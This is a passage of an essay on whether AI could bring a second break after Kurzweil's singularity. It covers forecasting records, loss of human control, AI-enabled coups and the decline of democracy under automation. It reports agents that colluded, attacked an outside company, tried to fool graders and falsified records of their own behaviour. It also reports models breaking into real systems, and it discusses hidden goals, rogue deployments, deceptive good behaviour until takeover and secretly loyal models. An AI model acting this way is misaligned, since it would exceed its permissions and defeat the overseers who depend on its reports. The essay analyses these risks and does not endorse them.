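Kurzweil's most important claim about what lies beyond the horizon is that the new intelligence will still be human. He expects that from about 2030, nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, will travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to computers. The machine part of each person's thinking would then at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so most human thinking would eventually take place in machines. On this view, people would keep control because they would be the ones becoming more intelligent. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*.

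Some of his other statements sound less reassuring. In 2001 he wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion that they could pull the plug. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he expected the acceleration to continue once technology "takes full control of its own progression". These remarks are consistent with the merger if only people who stay unenhanced lose control.

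Kurzweil expects superhuman intelligences to act as devoted servants to people who remain unenhanced, using a trivial part of their capacity. In a dialogue in the 2005 book, Molly, who lives in 2004, worries that her future machine assistant, George, will keep her happy and in the dark. George says that she can understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to be enhanced first. If she prefers to stay as she is, she depends on his goodwill. Kurzweil expects the machines to have "great respect" for their biological heritage, but that would not give unenhanced people a means of controlling them. Even on his account, then, there could be a lasting division between enhanced and unenhanced people.

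The merger also depends on timing. If machines surpass people before people can join with them, the two remain separate until merging becomes possible. Kurzweil's dates leave almost no gap, with human-level AI at the end of the 2020s and nanobots at about the same time. But engineers built the AI systems of 2026 by training them on huge quantities of text and other data, not by scanning brains, and this required no progress in connecting machines to neurons. Brain nanobots remain far off, so there may well be a gap, during which merging could not protect people.

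### What a curve for computing leaves out

Even if every date on the curve is right, the curve shows only how many calculations a given sum of money will buy. The model does not include governments, employers or wages, so the same curve could come true under a democracy or a dictatorship, and with most people employed or out of work.

Kurzweil's writing about the dot-com years shows that some important events can't be predicted from a smooth curve. In 2001 he argued that the economic growth of the 1990s "was not a bubble" and that recessions were likely to be shallow and short. By 2005 he was writing about the "Internet bubble", in which share prices had risen far beyond what even exponential growth could justify. The two statements are strictly compatible, since the first concerns output and the second share prices. He pointed out that Internet use had grown smoothly through both boom and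 bust. That was a success for his method, but nobody could have predicted the crash from the curve for Internet use, and the crash cost people their jobs and savings. The severe recession of 2008 and 2009 went against his forecast about recessions.

The best reply on his behalf is that the curve tracks prices, which affect who can get a technology. In Kurzweil's 2001 forecast, the computing power of one human brain costs $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. A technology that only the rich could afford at first would therefore soon be within reach of others.

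This is a good answer to the worry that ordinary people will never have access to the technology. It is less convincing about power, which depends on how much one party has compared with another. When $1,000 buys the equivalent of one brain, a billion dollars buys a million, and the ratio stays the same however far the price falls. The reply may even backfire on wages, because if a cent buys as much thinking as a person can do, people who are paid to think will be worse off, even though buyers benefit.

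Kurzweil could also say that he never needed to forecast winners. He wrote that each point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", yet the overall trend is smooth. That may be true, just as someone might predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves. But a second singularity would be part of that innovation and competition, which his method deliberately averages out.

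### How the predictions turned out

Unlike most forecasters, Kurzweil wrote down his predictions with dates, so other people can check them. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, praises his "accurate projections of what is likely to happen and when" in the publicity for *The Singularity is Nearer*, but independent scorers have rated his predictions less favorably.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised two scorings of predictions from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports the first, in which volunteers graded 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group recruited through the website Youtopia graded them more harshly. In the second scoring, 34 volunteers graded 105 predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray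 Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Predictions | Scored by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| For 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| For 2009 | Kurzweil | 94% (102 of 108) or 86% (127 of 147) | 6% or 14% |
| For 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

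The volunteers' percentages are rough. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the instructions for the second scoring, told assessors to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. One assessor of the 2009 set marked as false the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but marked as true the qualification that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which gained Kurzweil a point. He could also lose several points for one mistake. The assessors of the 2019 set all agreed on only five predictions, which they marked false, and these were mostly variations on the idea that virtual reality would be convincing and common.

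Nobody gave a rival forecaster the same test, so it is hard to say how good 42% is. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for claims this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, which seems fair. The fall from 42% at ten years to 24% at twenty is more worrying, because Kurzweil has also made predictions for 2045.

Neither scoring separated predictions about technology from predictions about society, but individual cases allow a rough comparison. Kurzweil did best on software. He predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 1998, and Deep Blue did so a year early. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that several of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, such as translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. The commenter also thought that he consistently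 overestimated how much hardware and biology would change. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil wrote that "By 2009, computers will disappear", with glasses and contact lenses drawing displays directly onto the retina. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. This pattern counts against the merger thesis, which requires biology and tiny hardware to keep up with software.

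The two predictions for 2019 that assessors rated most accurate were both about society. They were that the human underclass would still be an issue, and that privacy would still be a major political issue even though people had strong encryption. Neither was obvious in the optimistic mood of 1999, but both were forecasts that an existing problem would continue. Kurzweil did worse at predicting social change. He expected most teaching and most meetings to take place at a distance by 2019. That had not happened by then, though by some accounts it did happen a year later because of a pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

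Kurzweil's forecasts about software were more accurate than his forecasts of social change, although his forecasts that social patterns would continue also did well. A second singularity would be a large social change, and his record is weakest on forecasts of social change.

### Vinge's window in late 2026

Other forecasts of superhuman machines also have a mixed record. Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, though he knew that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same for thirty years. To avoid ambiguity, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and expected useful software to take longer, with many false starts.

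The thirty years ended in 2023 without the event, but the window stays open until 2030 and looks much more reasonable than it did for most of that time. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's AI system Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. Vinge's event would also require minds that exceed human ones in general, and the runaway that follows.

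Influential forecasts imply that by 2027 AI systems will complete tasks that would take a person years. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that 2026 data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than a benchmark, and that the gap between forecast and practice is growing. If he is right, machines can surpass people at some of the hardest problems in mathematics and still be worse than people at long, untidy jobs. Vinge's prediction deserves credit for coming close, but it has not yet been fulfilled.

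It also bears on Kurzweil's 2029 forecast. Because so many of his predictions came true late or not at all, a cautious reader might add ten years to his dates in every area except AI, where that correction now looks unwarranted.

Like Kurzweil, Vinge has so far been more accurate about what machines could do than about how they would affect people. He expected technological unemployment, with a shrinking elite doing all the truly productive work. By late 2026, machines were doing a good deal of high-level work, but mass unemployment had not arrived.

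### What forecasting contests can show

Forecasters today have a more rigorous way to test themselves than checking old books. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI programs give probabilities for events that will soon be decided. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points, and in spring 2026 by 1.25. Individual people still had an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every program. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a different set of questions.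 (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in such contests.)

These results are impressive, but they concern a different kind of problem. Typical questions in the spring round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. A forecaster can look up earlier deliveries, make an estimate, and find out within months how far off it was. Someone forecasting a singularity has no record of earlier ones to consult. Contest questions can also be settled only if the world stays orderly enough that, for example, a company still counts its cars and publishes the figure. An abrupt break in government or the economy could change how things work during the forecast period, so a method that learned from the old pattern would go wrong when people most needed it.

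Armstrong argues in *Assessing Kurzweil* that expert judgement is generally poor, especially when experts do not learn quickly whether they were right. Formal models do better, but choosing a model for an unprecedented event itself requires expert judgement. Anyone who agrees that biological evolution, computers and future AI all belong on one exponential curve can calculate a date for the Singularity, but no forecasting contest lasting a few months can test whether they do belong on one curve.

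Forecasts about social effects are even harder to score, because many of them are conditional. Armstrong and Sotala cite Hanson's forecast that a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment. Until somebody builds such an AI, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong, so it gives its author no track record.

Skill at short-range forecasting may still be useful as a singularity approaches. Good forecasters, human or machine, could estimate every few months how quickly the early symptoms Vinge wanted people to watch for were appearing, and might notice an upheaval while institutions still had time to respond.

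## Loss of human control as a second break

In a 1951 lecture, long before anyone could build a thinking machine, Alan Turing predicted that people would lose control of such machines. He said that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and he compared the outcome to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from that year, in which Turing considered whether people could stay in charge, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he said, people would feel greatly humbled as a species, so he saw that machines might surpass people without ruling them.

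I. J. Good (1959) predicted in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines that could design better machines. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace itself. In that case, losing control of the machine would slow the intelligence explosion, unless people let the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger.

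The best-known form of the condition, from Good (1966, usually dated to 1965), is that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. This is odd because people would have to trust the machine's advice before they had the means to control it.

The proviso also separates control from intelligence. People can stay in charge during an intelligence explosion if the machine is docile, but otherwise they may lose the ability to correct, stop or direct it. They might also lose control of machines no cleverer than they are, without any explosion. Of the two main accounts of how people could lose control, one describes a sudden loss and the other a gradual one.

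### A sudden takeover

In the sudden account, an AI system with goals its makers did not intend gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the text of three public lectures, defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today. In that situation, anyone who wanted to stop them, including an American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano helped invent the training technique that made ChatGPT possible and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

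Christiano's explanation of the unintended goals starts with how developers train AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent attempts a task, a scoring process rates the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so an agent may learn to pursue the score itself or something that happened to accompany high scores. Cheating can also raise the score. He says that when developers penalise cheating, agents sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

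The lead would come from AI systems taking over AI research. Christiano argued in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the whole period since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. People dispute whether progress would accelerate this much. If it did, developers would have very little time to find and correct a mistake in the goals of one generation of systems before it built the next.

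A system with the wrong goals would also have a reason to hide them. As long as people can retrain it or shut it down, open resistance would fail and good behaviour would keep it running. Once it could win, it would no longer have this reason to behave. Christiano expects such systems to have advantages in hacking, in politics and persuasion, in the use of drones and robots, and in designing weapons. A takeover of this kind would pass all three tests for a second singularity, since it concerns who is in charge, happens faster than institutions can respond, and leaves nobody able to undo it. (If the system seized power on behalf of a small group of people, the break would be in who rules, and some humans would still be in control.)

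Humans would lose control only if several things went wrong together. The system's unintended goals would have to extend beyond its current task, because an agent that only wants a high score today has little reason to take over the world. Developers would have to miss the problem during testing. The system would also need a lead over everyone, including other AI systems assigned to watch it, although those systems would offer no protection if they cooperated with it.

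### Control lost by small steps

In the gradual account, humans lose control without any machine rebelling. The account comes mainly from two 2025 works, by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which Jedlička (2026) summarises in order to criticise them in *Why do we need social singularity?*. According to his summary, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence their societies largely because the economy, the state and culture depend on them, and that this influence weakens as AI systems become more capable than human experts. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in decisions. In culture, AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, and may exploit people's weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no working means of democratic participation.

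The case of the state is easiest to follow in a single office. Suppose a ministry that pays pensions and benefits starts using AI.

1. The ministry buys systems that draft decisions as well as an experienced official does, for much less money. An official reads and signs each decision.
2. Signing now causes most of the delay, so officials read only a sample. The ministry stops replacing people who retire, and after some years hardly anyone there could decide a difficult case alone.
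3. Claimants use AI to write appeals, which multiply. Tribunals and auditors use AI to get through them, so the remaining humans mostly read one system's summary of what another system did.
4. Companies with few employees pay a growing share of the taxes, and machines do most of the administration. The government can now ignore a strike or a mass resignation that would once have stopped it.
5. A new minister promises to treat claimants better. She can give the order, but she needs the systems to draft the new rules, apply them and report on the results. If they have drifted away from what the public wants, nobody has both the knowledge and the position to put this right.

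Nobody seizes power at any stage. Each step saves money or time, and a minister who refused one would have to explain why her office was slower than others. The process doesn't require an intelligence explosion either. The systems only have to be as capable as a good official, and if AI progress stopped after the first step, the other four could still follow because they are changes in how people organise their work. Kulveit and colleagues assume more capable systems, but even those don't need to improve themselves.

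According to Jedlička, Kasirzadeh expects many smaller harms to accumulate, including manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each weakens a society's ability to absorb the others. When enough converge, they set off a chain of events that ends in irreversible collapse. Her version meets the test of abruptness more easily because the collapse is fast, even though the build-up is slow. The version by Kulveit and colleagues may never include a dramatic moment, so it meets the test only if laws, elections and courts adapt even more slowly than the offices around them change.

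It is less clear whether people could reverse a gradual loss. In the benefits office, the ministry could undo the second step by hiring officials. By the fifth step, it would have to train a generation of them while the systems kept paying pensions. That would be expensive but not obviously impossible, since countries have rebuilt their administrations after wars. Kulveit and colleagues consider the process effectively irreversible, but Jedlička objects that neither account allows for people noticing what is happening and organising against it.

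### Degrees of lost control

People who write about loss of control often mean very different events. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions and found that even the two with the widest backing differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

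An AI coding system wiped a company's entire production database after the user had told it to change nothing. The case arguably fits the European definition of loss of control, because the user had failed to direct the system. It does not fit the safety report's definition, because regaining control was simple.

Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Can people contain it? |
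|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | No |

The boundaries are based on a review of 130 works, which yielded 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Deviation covers damage up to about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from an American government threshold for events of national importance. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so none was a Deviation, and four ended in human extinction. The literature has concentrated on disasters and has few detailed cases of the small failures that people are likely to meet first.

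The scheme is useful for sorting accidents but less so for recognising a second singularity. Stix and colleagues rate each scenario on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But they use the same estimate of economic damage for both, so the scheme can't distinguish a terrible but brief disaster from a milder one that never ends. Gradual disempowerment could be of the second kind. In the benefits office, costs fall and the economy may well grow while people lose their influence, so economic damage would be a poor measure of the harm. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. Their idea of persistence also differs from lock-in, because harm can be interrupted without being reversed; they compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which leaves the fallen ones down.

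### What happened in 2026

Until recently, evidence about loss of control came mostly from thought experiments and laboratory tests. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the independent evaluator METR examined whether the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without public notice.

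A much larger incident took place at OpenAI in July, during a test of hacking skill that involved tens of thousands of agents and accidentally included some impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

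The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score by fooling the program that would grade them, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how that program worked. They were well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Agents also falsified records of their own behaviour in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only in small ways. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That is only partly reassuring, because people rely on the records of agents' behaviour to find out what they have done.

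The way the attack ended showed weak human control. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped at once on 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, after agents in a separate test had gained administrator access to one of the company's own computing clusters.

The incidents at Anthropic were smaller. The company's September 2026 assessment describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. Anthropic at first treated the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It found recklessness in pursuing the task and biased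 reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real.

Claude Mythos 5 was the worst case. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped when it realised the targets were real, but it continued in most re-runs. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

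Both companies' incidents count as loss of control under the European definition, because people could not reliably direct the systems, but not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people had a way to regain control and used it. The incidents probably count as Deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues use. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano describes the harm as very small in scale, though he thinks much more powerful systems with the same tendencies might do irreversible harm.

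These events do not appear to be a permanent loss of control, because the agents were trying to finish exercises or obtain scores, and their runs ended. Anthropic also reports progress in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, where that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But people regained control from systems that were not trying to keep it, so these cases do not show what would have happened if 700 well-organised agents had been working to stay hidden and keep running.

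The incidents also show hints of the gradual mechanism. Three people investigated the OpenAI case over six days on the company's premises, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic filter had picked out from 481 million. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. This is close to the third step in the benefits office, where people read one system's account of another.

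### How likely a permanent loss is

Christiano's warning carries extra weight because he changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as someone who had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and be made safe. In his November lectures, he said "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with some risk even in the next six to twelve months. He thinks many people would probably die during a takeover or shortly afterwards, and that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they survived.

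Reports of the lectures often mention a 50% chance, which is roughly the figure Christiano gave for a world that builds AI as quickly and easily as it can. He hopes the real risk is much lower, but he still calls it exceptionally high after allowing for realistic policies. In September, he had put his overall estimate at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He acknowledges that no model or set of comparable events supports such numbers. They are one well-informed person's judgement, but the risk would be alarming even if it were several times lower than 15%.

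He argues that people will soon find much of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his further argument that countries and companies that hold back from using powerful systems while rivals use them would face risks of their own.

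But people may not need to outthink a machine to control it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by an opponent in Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If Pinker is right, no system can work out how to defeat an army just by thinking in a data centre. It would have to try things, and trials take time, often fail and leave traces. People can also restrict a system without understanding its mind. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where companies use AI, what tools it has and what it may do without asking.

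The incidents support this argument. Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. OpenAI's agents closely illustrate Pinker's point. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they thought the grading program would also check how they had obtained it. They spent days trying to defeat that check, which, as far as METR understands, did not exist.

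However, the agents attacked an outside company largely because there was something they did not know. A system that can learn only by observation has a reason to seek access to more things to observe, and companies will give it a good deal of access for ordinary work. Alexander replies to Pinker that AI will exceed human intelligence at some point if it just keeps improving, as it has with each version of GPT. That doesn't refute the argument about experiments, because a more intelligent system would still have to learn about the world, though it would probably need fewer experiments and leave fewer traces.

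Restrictions also cost money, which makes them harder to keep. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into more important work with wider permissions. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be unintended goals or a simple malfunction, so fixing the systems' goals would not remove the danger, and people would have to maintain the safeguards indefinitely.

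The evidence so far suggests that developers can control systems like those of 2026 if they isolate them properly and watch them closely, which in July they did not. It is much weaker evidence about systems far more capable than their overseers. Restrictions on access also work better against a sudden takeover than against a gradual loss of control. Turing's remedy was to turn off the power at strategic moments, but a government that could no longer pay pensions or hear appeals without its AI systems could never turn them off without interrupting those services.

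## New power structures among people as a second break

An AI system that obeys every order can still bring about a second singularity, because the people who give the orders may stop needing anyone else. Humans would still control the machines, but the break would be in which humans hold power. Vinge feared a "sinister elite" of people with amplified minds, but an elite would not have to be smarter than other people if its machines were capable and obedient enough.

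Rulers have always depended on soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their decisions, and workers and taxpayers to fund them. Any of these people can refuse. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, the elected government fled, and the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Most army commanders would not fight the rebels. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the capital's transport and power. Kapp resigned after four days.

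With AI that could do the officials' work, Kapp could have issued orders and made payments without them. To defeat the strike, he would also have needed machines that could run trains and power stations, as well as armed machines to replace the rebel troops. Software is more advanced than robotics, so rulers will probably stop depending on officials before they stop depending on soldiers and electricians.

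People remove a bad ruler who is already in power mainly by refusing to cooperate, so a ruler whom nobody could refuse would be very hard to remove. Refusal does not always serve the public, however. In 1920, commanders refused to defend the elected government.

### One decision-maker at the top

The extreme case is a singleton, in which no rival can displace the decision-maker at the top. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, adds that this decision-maker must be safe from threats inside and outside its domain and must control the domain's major features, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. Bostrom also includes a moral code that spreads until everybody finds it worthwhile to follow and enforce it. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton that people hardly noticed if it only guaranteed security in the background.

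Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. People have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a single authority easier to maintain. A group with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. Support for a singleton could also grow because some problems, such as arms races, may have no solution while the world has many independent powers. A catastrophe would strengthen that support, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war.

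The historical trend is the weakest of these reasons. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up, so the biggest political units have recently been dividing as well as combining. The argument from a decisive lead is better, but it needs a fairly hard takeoff, since a rival a few months behind has time to catch up in a slow one. Bostrom also notes that widespread cryptography could make strong central control more difficult.

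He does not oppose singletons as such. One formed in advance by agreement might stop a single state or company from using superintelligence to take most of the world's resources. He mainly worries that a bad singleton would have no neighbours. When a state ruins its economy today, its citizens can emigrate, its competitors overtake it, and its reformers can point to countries that do better. A singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might be "perpetually stable", so its rise would be the hardest change in who rules to reverse.

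### Seizing a state with obedient machines

Plotters could use AI to seize power in their own country without controlling the world. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a very small group, or even one person, might do this in an established democracy.

A head of state could prepare a coup fairly openly by equipping the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Each time such a system replaces a person, fewer people would have to cooperate for the coup to succeed.

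Someone inside an AI company could seize power by secretly training models to serve him while they appear to serve their users, and then waiting for ministries and armies to install them. Because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, this hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without anyone adding it again.

The leaders of an AI project could also keep their best systems to themselves. If those systems were far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, the leaders would have the equivalent of a huge, skilled staff that nobody else could hire.

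Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on safeguards before AI becomes this capable. They propose that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that military systems not all answer to one person. Outside experts would examine models for hidden loyalties, and companies would protect the training process from tampering. Several independent parties would have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no group could monopolise them.

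Most of these proposals make refusal possible again by letting machines or additional people reject orders. Letting machines refuse conflicts with advice for preventing a loss of human control, which calls for machines that people can always correct and shut down. A system that refuses unlawful orders also has to judge which orders are lawful, and people dispute this during a coup. In Berlin in 1920, for example, two governments claimed to be the legal one. A sensible compromise might be a machine that may decline to act but may never resist being switched off. Such a machine would have been enough to stop Kapp's payments, but it would not stop a plotter who could replace it with a more compliant one.

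Someone plotting a coup would have to trust his AI systems with the whole operation, because a large staff brought in to check on them might refuse to take part. If the systems had goals he did not know about, the coup would give them their best opportunity to take power themselves. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would make both kinds of second singularity more likely.

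A dispute in early 2026 showed what can happen when the refusal comes from a developer. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the US Defense Department responded to Anthropic's refusal on safety grounds by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. The same day, OpenAI said it would supply models for classified networks instead. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics think its contract would still allow a wide range of military uses, including spying on US citizens. The refusals of 1920 worked because so many people refused at once, but a government that can turn to another supplier the same day can get around a single developer's refusal. Competition between developers can therefore weaken a check on the state even while it spreads power among companies.

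### Democracy after automation

Rulers who no longer depend on the public might also dismantle democracy slowly, without a coup. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that this is more likely than not over the next several centuries. He first notes that states have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Trends that last two centuries often reverse. For example, some small Greek states were close to proper democracies for about that long before the practice died out.

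Garfinkel explains the recent rise of democracy with a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when it threatens them less and refusing it becomes riskier. Landowners had a lot to fear from voters, because a government can easily divide an estate among the people who farm it. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefit from some things voters want, such as schools. Refusing democracy also became riskier. Industry gathered workers in cities, where they could organise. Armies needed mass recruitment, and long supply chains made unrest more expensive.

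Full automation would remove most of these incentives. Strikes and resistance to conscription would achieve nothing, and machines could suppress protests. Elites would also have more to fear from elections. Most people would live on welfare payments or investments, so they might demand extensive redistribution, and governments could provide it without disrupting production. Education would no longer make a workforce more valuable. Garfinkel compares the present to a valley between industrialisation and automation where democracy happens to grow well, though he warns against relying heavily on any theory of why it grew. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also argues that modern democracy depends on unusual conditions that may not last, and links their loss to a democratic decline he thinks has already begun.

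The record of earlier trends is less discouraging than it first looks. Garfinkel himself observes that Christianity and Islam have kept spreading for well over a thousand years, and he does not count how many two-century trends lasted and how many reversed. The economic theory also does not easily explain India, which became a democracy while most of its people still farmed.

Another difficulty is that Acemoglu and Robinson's theory mainly explains why elites grant people the vote. In a country that already has elections, somebody would have to take the vote away, and an elected government would at first control the machines that police the streets. An elite might therefore have a strong incentive to end democracy but no means of doing so. So it matters whether a state is already democratic when it stops needing its people's work.

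### Income from AI and income from oil

Oil already gives some states an income that hardly depends on their citizens. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, use these states to predict what AI will do. A government funded by taxes on a varied economy earns more when its people are more productive, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. An oil state needs only enough investment to get the oil to port, and economists call the poor results the resource curse.

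Drago and Laine expect AI to put most states in this position, because governments will collect their revenue from the companies that build and use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine propose that the curse is taking hold if other governments begin to depend on AI companies as these two depend on oil. This indicator is useful because anyone can check it every year, but it measures a government's incentives and not its response to them.

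Oil states have treated their people very differently from one another. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades afterwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they think their people might otherwise overthrow them.

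Norway did better than either. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Another study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This supports the idea that the starting point matters, and it should somewhat reassure people in established democracies.

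Norway's example is only partly reassuring. Oil gave its government money, but the government still needed Norwegians to teach children, run ministries and defend the border. AI could provide both the money and the workers. Oman's example is even less reassuring, because its people benefited from their ruler's fear of revolt, which Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove. They also point out that an oil state has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out, whereas AI does not run out.

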